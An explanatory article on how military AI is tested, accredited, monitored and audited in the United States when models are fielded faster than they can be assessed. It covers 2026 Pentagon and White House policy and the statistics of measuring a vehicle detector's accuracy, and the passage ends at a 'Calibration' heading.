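# Auditing and testing military AI when it is fielded faster than it can be assessed

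## What is assessed, by whom and at which stage

Assessing military AI means finding out whether an AI system does its job well, safely and lawfully enough for an armed force to use it. It includes laboratory measurement, trials with soldiers, security and legal approvals, checks on systems already in service, and inspection by outsiders. Most of the public record comes from the United States, because the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which a 2025 executive order rebranded the Department of War) publishes much of its testing guidance.

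Test offices and approving officials designed their procedures for equipment that rarely changes, so test results stayed valid for a long time. Armed forces now field AI models, or give them to units for real use, soon after the models are built. They also replace those models often. An assessment may therefore finish after the system has entered service, or cover a version that units no longer use. What evidence can then justify relying on the system, and who can stop its use when that evidence is missing?

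### The kinds of military AI

The Pentagon defines AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress. Pentagon officials told GAO of 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. The definition includes older software that follows rules written by hand, which the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes as "just software" for testing purposes. The new difficulties for testers come from machine learning, in which a model learns its procedure from a large number of examples.

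Object detectors, which find and name things in images or video, are the most familiar military case. Maven, a US system begun in 2017, does this so that analysts can turn quickly to unusual activity. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects GAO surveyed included weapons for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage.

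To build a detector that marks military vehicles in drone video, developers collect footage, and people draw a box around every truck and tank in it. A training program then adjusts the model until its boxes match the human ones. These human boxes are the ground truth, the correct answers against which testers score the model's output. As the drone flies, the model processes each frame, draws a box wherever the pixels resemble a vehicle from the training footage, and attaches a label and a confidence score. An analyst then decides what to do about it. The training footage might come from dry, open country in summer, while the unit that receives the detector flies over wooded hills in winter.

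The detector's boxes may go directly into a decision-support system, which gathers information and proposes options to people. Maven has grown into such a system. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, merges data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. Much decision support is more routine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists forecasting maintenance and matching personnel to jobs alongside intelligence analysis and planning.

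Autonomous weapons are harder to define. Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means. The Department of Defense guidebook helps somewhat by distinguishing autonomy, which is the delegation of a task to a machine, from AI, which is one means of carrying the task out. A gun that fires at incoming missiles using hand-written rules is autonomous without any machine learning, whereas the vehicle detector uses machine learning but has no authority to act. Simple autonomy has already reached the battlefield, and *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports of its use to guide drones in Ukraine. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which remains in effect, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment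 over the use of force". As CNN noted, the directive leaves open what counts as appropriate.

General-purpose language models, which produce text and computer code on request, came last and spread quickly. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced its GenAI.mil portal for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The portal began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Its version of ChatGPT is meant for unclassified paperwork in areas such as planning and logistics. Agents are language models that carry out a series of actions with software tools, and GAO found them among the uses it examined. Language models are hard to test, whether or not they act as agents, because people use them for tasks that nobody trained them to do. Testers have to find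 out how well a model performs a given task and which other tasks it can be trusted with.

In practice these kinds are used together. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during Epic Fury. According to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, Claude sped up target analysis, produced other intelligence and simulated battlefield scenarios. One screen can therefore show a detector's boxes and a language model's summary of them, and if the detector makes an error, the summary may repeat it to the commander in fluent prose.

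### The assessment chain

Testers distinguish a test, which measures how a system performs, from an evaluation, which judges whether that performance is good enough for the system's purpose. Both contribute to assurance, the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use. In the United States, this evidence accumulates over six stages.

The developer's test, officially "developmental test and evaluation", comes first. Contractors and government test teams run the model on data held back from training to measure whether the system meets the technical requirements in its specification. If it falls short, it goes back to the engineers. For the vehicle detector, this would be the first test on labelled frames from outside the training set.

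In an operational test, ordinary users operate the system under conditions as close to combat as testers can arrange. Each military service designates a test agency, which uses its own data and checks whether users can predict the system's behaviour and react when it goes wrong. The Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires the agency to keep this data from the developers. The agency reports on whether the system is effective and suitable for the mission, and the Pentagon's operational test office oversees the larger programmes. *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, describes the traditional sequence, in which a system is cleared for fielding if it passes and returns to the developer's test if it fails.

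Accreditation is a responsible official's formal permission to use a system, usually on a given network. For software on US government networks, this permission is called an authority to operate. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) describes how a programme classifies the sensitivity of its data, installs and documents the matching safeguards, and submits to an assessment, after which a senior official accepts the cybersecurity risk or declines to. The authority covers particular people, processes and technology on a particular mission, so a second unit that wants the same software for a different mission currently needs a separate one.

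Weapons must also pass policy and legal reviews. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires two policy reviews for autonomous weapons. Before formal development, a panel examines the design, the test plans and how the weapon is meant to be used. Before fielding, reviewers check that the testing was adequate and complete. Lawyers separately consider whether the law of war permits the weapon. The vehicle detector may never go through any of these reviews because it only marks objects for an analyst, even though the boxes it draws can start the process that leads to a strike.

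Monitoring starts once units have the system. The programme manager has to plan for it, and test organisations support it with records of unexpected results and methods for detecting drift. Drift is a change in the world, the input data or the model that makes earlier test results unreliable. For as long as the system is in service, monitoring informs repeated decisions about whether to leave it unchanged, retrain it, return to an earlier version, switch it off or send it back for testing.

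The last stage is the audit, in which people outside the programme examine whether officials took the required steps and what those steps showed. GAO did this for its report by reviewing the Pentagon's guidance on responsible AI, interviewing officials and examining selected uses. It then recommended that the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is responsible for that guidance, define roles in its coordinating forum and address its staffing needs. Such an audit can only advise, so GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

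Real programmes do not follow this order neatly. The first review of an autonomous weapon happens before there is anything to test, and the National Academies committee found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI. It also noted that the Air Force had added Maven's capabilities to larger systems already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. Harper reports that it was not until March 2026 that the deputy secretary of defense directed that Maven become a formal programme of record, the status around which the Pentagon organises much of its budgeting and oversight.

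### Six different questions

Each stage assesses something different, so a good result at one is little evidence of how the system would do at the others. The vehicle detector could pass any of them and still have the fault listed in the right-hand column.

| Stage | Question | A fault that can survive a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Developer test | Does it work? | Hurried analysts accept its false boxes |
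| Operational test | Does it work with its users? | An intruder can alter the video feed |
| Network accreditation | Is it secure? | It labels farm tractors as armoured vehicles |
| Weapons review | Is it lawful and within policy? | The enemy has since changed its camouflage |
| Monitoring in use | Does it still work? | Officials skipped a required review |
| Outside audit | Did officials follow the rules? | They followed every rule, and it fails in snow |

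These questions are easiest to confuse when only one approval is public. When the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its portal, it indicated in press releases that both had cleared Impact Level 5, which Vincent describes as the highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive but unclassified data. That clearance concerns where data may go, so a logistics officer cannot use it to judge whether the model will summarise a supply report correctly.

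The stages depend on one another, however. Reviewers of an autonomous weapon judge whether tests that someone else ran were adequate. Monitoring needs an earlier measurement for comparison, and auditors need records. If the operational test never happens, the later stages can still formally go ahead, but with much less evidence.

### Why a trained model is different

In conventional software, an engineer can in principle trace a wrong output to a line of code. A trained model's code mostly specifies how to multiply numbers, called parameters, and the model's behaviour depends on their values. A vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense guidebook says they generally have no straightforward interpretation. Nobody wrote a rule for what a tank looks like, so there is no rule to inspect. The training process doesn't reliably show how a model will behave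 either, because two runs on the same examples can produce different models. Testers therefore have to rely on observing what the model does.

Testing by observation works well for an aircraft. Test pilots fly at selected speeds and altitudes, and engineers fill in the values between them, because physics gives good reason to expect performance to change smoothly. Engineers know beforehand where it will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. The result is an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which performance has been shown. The Department of Defense's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* notes that machine learning has no comparable theory. Failures can be scattered through the middle of the envelope as well as at its edges. A detector that finds a parked truck at noon and at four o'clock may miss it at two, when the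 shadow of a branch falls across the bonnet.

Standard test plans therefore tend to make such systems look more predictable than they are. The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and searching deliberately for the worst case, using each trial's result to choose the next. For some models, mathematical methods can also set an upper limit on the error. Ordinary software can also fail suddenly, so the difference is partly one of degree. But the search for the worst case has no clear stopping point, and the National Academies committee thought it certain that a model in service would meet conditions absent from its training data.

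Retraining can shift parameters throughout a model, so it is harder to work out which functions an update affects than when a radar gets a better antenna. Adding winter footage to the vehicle detector's training data may improve it over snow but unintentionally make it worse over sand, and every unit that installs the new version gets both changes. Testers therefore have to check each update under the old conditions as well as the new ones.

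How much testing to repeat after an update is a matter of judgement. For systems that can lead directly to lethal effects, the National Academies committee agreed with the operational test office that a substantive update needs its own operational test before fielding, if necessary a short one in simulation. Drawing on Maven's history, the committee also expected that later versions would mostly need less testing than earlier ones, depending on the scope of the changes. That is reasonable, but scope is difficult to judge in advance. Even after a dataset change as small as a few hundred new images, it takes a test to show how much the detector has changed.

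## Why AI systems reach units before their assessment is finished

The Pentagon's leaders have ordered a pace of fielding that leaves little time for such tests. A model should be in use 30 days after a company releases it, but assessment starts when testers get the model and tends to take months.

### The fielding schedule

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the 30-day limit on 9 January 2026, in the AI strategy memo of the Department of War (2026). He wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors for the latest frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models on the market, to reach units within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat delivery within 30 days as a primary criterion when they choose future models. Hegseth set no comparable deadline for finding out whether a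 model does military work well. The benchmarks he ordered within 90 days are for "model objectivity", by which he meant freedom from ideological tuning.

The memo lists test and evaluation among its "blockers", which also include authorities to operate, contracting and hiring. To clear them, Hegseth created a Barrier Removal Board under the department's research and engineering chief. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. It can't waive the operational test of major weapons programmes, because Congress wrote that into law. But Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's test manual for AI are department policy, so the board appears able to waive much of what they require.

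An official who waives a test can compensate, for example by monitoring the model more closely or limiting it to routine paperwork. But the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman pointed out to WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy doesn't mention any such controls. Hegseth's view was that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he called barriers in testing and accreditation "operational risks".

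President Trump then extended the push for speed to all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June, replaced a Biden administration memorandum and has four "pillars". Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay". Under adaptation, they should use many suppliers and fit commercial models to their intended use. Under assurance, they must take "rigorous" security and functionality measures, including testing. Under accountability, commanders and agency heads remain answerable for lawful use. Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, with waivers of up to a year, and set deadlines for most of the other tasks.

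| Due | Tasks in Memorandum 11 |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 (90 days) | Update Directive 3000.09; issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems; issue a classified annex; plan for more computing power, including an AI test range if there is money for it |
| 3 October 2026 (120 days) | Speed up purchases of new models from several vendors; submit standard test methods for review; write a strategy for AI risk and baseline security; start exchanges of data and models; train staff; form security partnerships with companies; begin recruiting a reserve of outside experts |

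Hegseth's strategy requires deployment of new models within a month. Kane and Chaudhry attribute this rule to Trump's memorandum, which sets no such deadline. Their broader complaint that adoption runs ahead of assurance is better supported. The order to adopt took effect immediately, but the standard test methods were due for internal review four months later and publication some time after that.

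Other readers view Trump's national security AI memo more favorably. In the joint commentary *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the administration is treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. *Speed Over Caution* (2026), by the staff of the military affairs site Small Wars Journal, identifies the underlying assumption that speed and safety can proceed in parallel. Whether they can depends largely on how long the tests take compared with the life of a model.

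### One model from release to replacement

Suppose a company releases a language model on 1 March and a new version every four months after that. A headquarters wants to use the model to summarise the vehicle detector's reports for a commander. Testers need three months to collect past reports and write reference summaries to serve as ground truth, then one month for a developer's test and two for an operational test with a working staff. Assume, generously, that an official can extend an existing authority to operate to each new version within the 30 days. These durations are invented, but the order of events is realistic.

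| Date | Version in use | Checks finished on that version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None (company releases version 1) | The company's own benchmarks |
| 31 March | Version 1 | Network security |
| 31 May | Version 1 | Network security; test data now ready |
| 30 June | Version 1 | Network security, developer's test |
| 31 July | Version 2, released on 1 July | Network security, developer's test |
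| 30 September | Version 2 | Network security, developer's test, operational test |
| 1 December | Version 3, released on 1 November | Network security, developer's test |

The headquarters uses version 1 for 122 days but has the results of a developer's test for only the last 31. The operational test of version 1 would end on 31 August, a month after the staff stopped using that version, so a sensible team would drop the test and start testing version 2.

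Version 2 does much better, mostly because the testers already have their reports and reference summaries before the model arrives. They can finish the developer's test by the day it arrives, and the operational test covers the second half of its time in use. But this improvement depends on the time between releases. If the company released a version every two months, each operational test would end at about the time the next version replaced the one it covered.

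No case in the public record has a complete set of dates, but ChatGPT's arrival on the GenAI.mil portal shows how slow even the security stage can be. OpenAI announced the project on 9 February 2026 in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). In mid-June the company expected to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026). Users got it on 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) quotes a former defense official who called the preparation "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's network infrastructure, has to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, and assemble the data the model will draw on. The National Security Agency looks for ways that an attacker could get in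 or the model could get out.

Nextgov doesn't say which version of ChatGPT the portal received, so it's unclear how old the model was when it arrived. Later versions may arrive faster now that the environment exists. But the delay suggests that the 30-day rule hasn't removed every check. The military waited for security checks before fielding the model, at least for paperwork on the unclassified portal, but there is no public sign that it also waited for a measurement of how well the model plans or summarises.

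Replacement can come just as abruptly for reasons unrelated to performance. After a contract dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon began removing the company's models from its classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the workloads had moved to other vendors by 10 September, and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Whatever analysts had learned about Claude's mistakes during Operation Epic Fury concerned a model they no longer had. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok "way faster". That feedback is useful, but a model that is fast and well liked can still get a convoy's location wrong.

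### What slows assessment down

Some of the delay comes from a shortage of people. A tester of military AI needs to understand machine learning and usually needs a security clearance, which Kane and Chaudhry say takes most of a year. If the Pentagon hires an engineer on the day a model is released, two or three newer versions may therefore come out before that engineer starts meaningful work. The offices best placed to do the testing have also lost staff.

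Computing power is also scarce. Testers can't run classified reports through a model on an ordinary commercial server, so they need machines approved for that level of secrecy. According to Kane and Chaudhry, accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes six to eighteen months, or more than two years if it is classified or complex. The test range in Memorandum 11 might eventually help, but Trump made it subject to available funds.

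The Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its contracts with vendors didn't secure the rights, Kane and Chaudhry report. The same contracts could plausibly hinder the building of test sets, and the department relies heavily on benchmarks that vendors supply. Hegseth's strategy now requires any office in the department that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office to justify the refusal within seven days. That rule is sensible, but it can't secure rights that the government never bought. Even data that the department does own may be in poor shape. In an interview for Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Chief Digital and AI Office, said that none of its AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order".

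Testers have to repeat all of this work for each new version of a model. On 1 May the Pentagon went from one approved frontier vendor to eight on its most highly classified networks. If each of the eight released three versions a year, testers would face 24 versions annually, or one about every fifteen days. There are good reasons to have several vendors. Michael argues that reliance on one left the military exposed if that company fell behind, and he says the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week". But a department that wants to switch freely between models must either test all of them or switch to one it hasn't tested. Under Memorandum 11, agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so testers would at least know when their results had gone out of date.

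It is also unclear who is responsible for the testing. Trump told the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard test methods, so Kane and Chaudhry slightly overstate the problem when they complain that Memorandum 11 names no office responsible for assurance. But Trump did not assign any particular office to apply those methods to each new version. By August, the Pentagon also had not set up the bodies that Congress had authorised to help.

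Incentives also favour fielding systems early. Hegseth ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity" and cycle time for the strategy's main projects, and the Chief Digital and AI Office ranks a wider set of AI efforts by speed and impact. Decisions about which systems to keep funding will rest mainly on measures of usage and "mission impact". Mission impact could in principle reflect whether a model is right, but usage is much easier to count, and a boss can raise it by ordering staff to use AI. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. Each of those sessions would count as usage, even if the model made the product worse. Programme managers also have a reason not to look for serious faults, because finding one would slow the delivery they have to report.

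### The missed July deadline

Hegseth's strategy also named seven "pace-setting projects" and gave them six months, until 9 July 2026, to hold a first demonstration with their intended users. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

They don't break this down by project, and progress seems to have been uneven. GenAI.mil, one of the seven, had been running since December. It had almost 1.7 million users by 2 July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and offer commanders options, was unveiled by the Pentagon on 25 June (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*), but an announcement isn't the same as a demonstration by users. Swarm Forge, which pairs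 combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, was at an earlier stage. Five weeks before the deadline, it had only just chosen 25 companies for an event called Crucible 2 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*).

There is little evidence that testing caused the delay, although Hegseth had listed it among the blockers. The department gave no reason. In the spring, the visible work on Swarm Forge was still the search for companies to take part. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points to money, and Kane and Chaudhry point to a general lack of capacity. The Barrier Removal Board had also had its powers for six months by then. If test rules that it could waive had been the main obstacle, it would probably have waived them, although the public record doesn't show whether it ever tried.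 The missed date is also weak evidence that anyone was testing the projects carefully.

### The case for fielding first

While a unit waits for a tested system, its people keep doing the job the old way and making the same errors. Suppose analysts miss ten missile launchers a month without a new detector and would miss seven with it. During six months of testing, they would miss eighteen launchers that they would have found with the detector, and some of those launchers will fire. This argument works even for a poor detector, as long as it is better than what the unit has now. The same reasoning applies to civilians if AI makes strikes more precise, as Trump says it can in Memorandum 11.

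Waiting also carries risk because adversaries keep adapting. At the launch of the CNAS report on testing, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that without regular updates an AI system goes stale, the adversary corrupts it, and "it'll be worse than not having AI in the first place". A model that passed every test last year may therefore be more dangerous than a new, untested one. Annett and Giordano (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael believes the department has historically deployed too little AI. On that view, caution has long put the military at a disadvantage.

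Real use also reveals problems that laboratory tests don't. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, gave an example at the same event, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had built an autonomous dogfighting program that comfortably beat a human pilot in simulation. When DARPA put it in a real aircraft, with a test pilot aboard who could take over, many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers made the test pilots switch it off at once. More simulation might never have shown this, because the simulated aircraft had no human aboard to react. Hegseth wants to learn from the field in the same way, with feedback from operators "within days not years".

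Finally, the old procedures suit other kinds of equipment. Shanahan recalled that the Air Force used to upgrade its command software in blocks every couple of years, which left time for developmental tests, operational tests and a staged introduction. With AI, Shanahan expects updates "in hours and days". Wallin also worries about applying one heavy process to everything, because an AI tool for personnel paperwork needs much lighter testing than a weapon. The gains from adopting office tools quickly may be large. According to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), the Pentagon told Congress that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete exercise order in six weeks with nine writers, work that usually takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That figure does not measure the quality of the order.

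This case is largely convincing for office software, where errors usually do little harm and a person can correct them. It is weaker for targeting. The launcher calculation holds only if the detector helps. If analysts come to rely on it and miss twelve launchers a month instead of seven, fielding it six months early causes twelve extra misses and prevents none. Only measurement can show whether the detector helps or makes analysts less accurate. In the last public comparison, from 2024, human analysts identified objects more accurately than Maven did. Mitchell (2026), in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*, also reports that some early results in the services have fallen short of the hype.

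Learning from use also requires someone to find out what the right answer was. DARPA's test pilots could see at once that a manoeuvre was alarming. An analyst who passes on a wrongly labelled truck may never learn of the error, particularly if a strike destroys the evidence. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody can state how many of Maven's identifications during Epic Fury were correct. If they are right, Maven's extensive use there produced very little evidence about its accuracy.

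Shanahan wants faster updates, but he also warns that if systems are rushed out for fear of losing to China, troops will discover on the battlefield that the systems don't work as intended. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators tend to bypass a system they don't trust, so a model can reach every unit on time and still go unused.

Finishing the tests first does not guarantee that a system will be safe, however. In 2003 US Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Kane and Chaudhry cite this as a warning against fielding systems before anyone has identified how they fail, but they also note that the Patriot had been tested for decades. The case is better evidence that operators need a way to question a machine than that more testing would have saved the crews.

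A closer precedent for fielding first is the MRAP, a mine-resistant vehicle. In 2007 roadside bombs were killing many US troops riding in flat-bottomed Humvees in Iraq. The Pentagon ordered thousands of MRAPs from several manufacturers and shipped them while testing continued at home. Testers found faults, and mechanics modified vehicles already in the field. The MRAPs also proved too heavy and clumsy for much of Afghanistan, so the Pentagon bought a lighter model. Even so, few people would now argue that the troops should have waited for testing to finish.

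The gamble on the MRAP was a good one partly because engineers understood why a V-shaped hull deflects a blast and could confirm that it did with a few explosions on a test range. Later changes to the suspension didn't alter the hull, whereas retraining a detector can change the behavior that was tested. An armed force that wanted to follow the MRAP example with a targeting model would first need a quick, independent test of whether analysts do better with the model than without it.

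## Measuring accuracy before fielding

Before anyone can judge whether analysts do better with a detector than without it, testers need to know how accurate the detector is by itself. The developer's test measures this. The arithmetic is simple, but the results are easy to misread, usually in a way that makes the detector seem better than it is. Suppose a brigade stationed among wooded hills wants to use the vehicle detector this winter, but the developers trained it on footage of dry, open country in summer.

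### The task and the pass mark

Testers start by writing down what the detector has to do and under what conditions. "Find vehicles" is too vague to test. A testable requirement might be to mark every truck and tracked vehicle in daylight video, filmed from 1,000 to 3,000 metres up, over woodland, farmland and snow, in any weather short of fog. These conditions form the operating envelope that the test has to cover. Good scores in daylight would not show how well the detector works at night.

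Testers need a pass mark, and a badly chosen one does harm. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical chemical-agent detector whose contractor is rewarded for catching attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that the detector may raise too many false alarms for troops to use it. The department therefore wants testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise, and to warn the programme manager if commanders want something else.

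Maven's first models had no formal pass mark. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), the full report of the Air Force study, describes how the Maven team tested each model in the laboratory and in flight, then fielded it if users agreed that it had performed adequately compared with their existing methods. The committee saw advantages in this flexibility, because testers who hold AI to a narrow specification may reject a system that does better than expected overall. It also warned that loose requirements can lead to contracts that don't match what users need. Another drawback is that outsiders can't check an informal agreement the way they could check a number.

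### Images the model has not seen

Developers commonly hold back 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing, according to the guidebook, and may give part of it to independent testers. The model must never train on these images, because it could then score well by memorising them. If developers split video frames at random between training and testing, they will test the model on near copies of its training images, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. They can avoid this by holding back whole flights.

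Even with a clean split, the held-back footage was shot in summer, so a high score on it shows only that the detector works in conditions like those it trained on. The brigade's testers need new video of wooded hills in winter.

The National Academies committee calls data sound if every image is a legitimate example of what the camera would deliver, and complete if the images cover everything the detector could encounter. Completeness is much harder, because footage seldom includes rare events and can't include events that haven't happened yet. Developers can fill some gaps with simulated images. But a model may learn to rely on a pattern in simulated snow that real snow lacks, and neither its developers nor its users can tell in advance which patterns will matter.

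People then label the new footage, and their mistakes distort the score. If labellers draw boxes around five rocks and call them trucks, a perfect detector will appear to have missed five trucks. A comparison with human analysts is even more sensitive to labelling, because if the analysts' own boxes serve as ground truth, the analysts will score 100% by definition. Testers can avoid the problem by parking vehicles on a range and recording their positions, or by labelling from sharper images than the detector and the analysts receive.

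Most of the work is in preparing the data. Once a withheld test set exists, testing can be very fast. The National Academies committee reports that one developer working on Maven built a system that cut the time for evaluating a vendor's model from months to hours. That speed helps a great deal when new versions arrive every few months, though such systems measure only the model's accuracy in isolation. A test set also becomes less reliable if developers see their score after every attempt and keep adjusting the model to raise it, because the model gradually comes to fit those particular images.

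### Hits, misses and false alarms

When the detector runs, a program compares its boxes with the ground truth. A common rule counts two boxes as a match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover. Testers then sort the results into four outcomes. Suppose the footage shows 20,000 objects, of which 100 are vehicles and the rest are things like sheds, boulders and hay bales. The detector finds 95 of the vehicles and wrongly marks 5% of the other objects as vehicles.

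| | Detector marks it | Detector ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (100) | 95 hits (true positives) | 5 misses (false negatives) |
| Other object (19,900) | 995 false alarms (false positives) | 18,905 correct rejections (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of real vehicles that the detector finds, here 95 out of 100. The false-alarm rate is the share of other objects that it marks by mistake, 995 out of 19,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are right, 95 out of 1,090, or 8.7%.

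A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate for this detector, even though more than nine in ten of its alerts on this footage would be wrong. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is even less informative, because the detector scores 95% while a program that never marked anything would score 99.5%.

Precision is so low because vehicles are rare. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it depends entirely on how common they are:

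| Share of objects that are vehicles | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 200 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% |

Developers often have a good reason to test on images with many vehicles, because they learn more about recall from each hour of labelling. But precision in such a test is almost no guide to precision in a search over empty countryside. A buyer should ask what share of the test objects were real targets and compare it with the share the unit expects to see.

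A detector with 8.7% precision may still be worth having. If an analyst needs ten seconds to check an object, checking all 20,000 takes about 56 hours, while checking only the 1,090 alerts takes about three. Checking only the alerts misses five vehicles if the analyst stays attentive through hundreds of false alarms, and only a test with people can show whether that happens. The same detector would be useless for picking targets without an analyst checking its alerts.

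Testers can also adjust the balance between missed vehicles and false alarms by changing the confidence score a box needs before the detector shows it. Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 0.5%. The detector then finds 80 vehicles and raises about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of its alerts are right. Someone searching for mobile missile launchers might prefer the old setting, while someone short of analysts might prefer the new one. Developers often combine precision and recall in a single figure, such as the F1 score, which gives them equal weight. The Department of Defense warns that commanders seldom value them equally, so the setting with the best combined score may be one that commanders would not choose.

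Even measured recall is uncertain. If the pass mark is 90%, finding 95 out of 100 objects is not quite enough to show, with the customary 95% confidence, that a detector's recall is above the mark. A detector whose true recall was exactly 90% would find at least 95 about 6% of the time, by luck. The overall figure can also hide much worse results for particular places or kinds of object.

### How many trials are enough

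An official from the Pentagon's operational test office asked the National Academies committee, "How much testing is enough?" and acknowledged that the office did not yet have test designs for AI as well proven as its older ones. Statistics can at least provide a minimum amount of testing.

Suppose testers worry about one serious error, such as marking an ambulance as an armoured vehicle, and want to show that it is rare. If the detector makes this error on a fraction *p* of trials, it has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting through one trial cleanly. Its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without any error is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Testers choose *n* so that a detector this bad would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record:

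n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without an error. For a rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995. The number of error-free trials needed is roughly three divided by the target error rate. If testers want to allow for one error and still show a rate below 1%, they have to plan for 473 trials from the start.

The trials must also be independent, and successive frames of a video are not. At 30 frames a second, 299 frames show the same ambulance for about ten seconds, which is closer to one trial than to 299.

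A test result applies only to the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. For example, a detector might work perfectly except in snow, where it always fails. If one test scene in 200 has snow, its overall failure rate is 0.5%, and it has a 22% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. After such a pass, the testers would report a failure rate below 1%. That would be correct for the mix of scenes they sampled, but a brigade using the detector in winter would find that it fails whenever there is snow.

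The number of trials grows quickly if testers run 299 in each set of conditions. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two altitudes make 24 combinations, which require 7,176 trials. Also varying the time of day, the camera model and the enemy's camouflage would soon require more trials than testers could run.

### The gaps between test points

Aircraft testers avoid testing most combinations of conditions by measuring a few points and interpolating between them. Interpolation is unsafe for a learned model, because a small change in an image's pixels can completely change the model's answer anywhere in its operating range.

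Sensitivity to small changes in input also makes failures hard to reproduce. Testers can fly the same route at the same hour, but they can't recreate every pixel, so an error may disappear on one flight and return on a later one. The Department of Defense concludes that testing has to be iterative and continue after fielding.

Testers can slightly alter an image that the detector handles correctly, by adding noise or changing the brightness, and check whether the answer stays the same. This shows where the model is fragile, at least for the alterations they thought to try. Engineers can also add a monitor that checks each frame as it arrives. If a frame looks unlike anything in the training data, the monitor switches to a simpler, more dependable method or passes the frame to a person. The guidebook calls this runtime assurance. It can make the whole system much safer, but testers must also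 show that the monitor recognises unfamiliar frames and that the fallback works.

### Calibration

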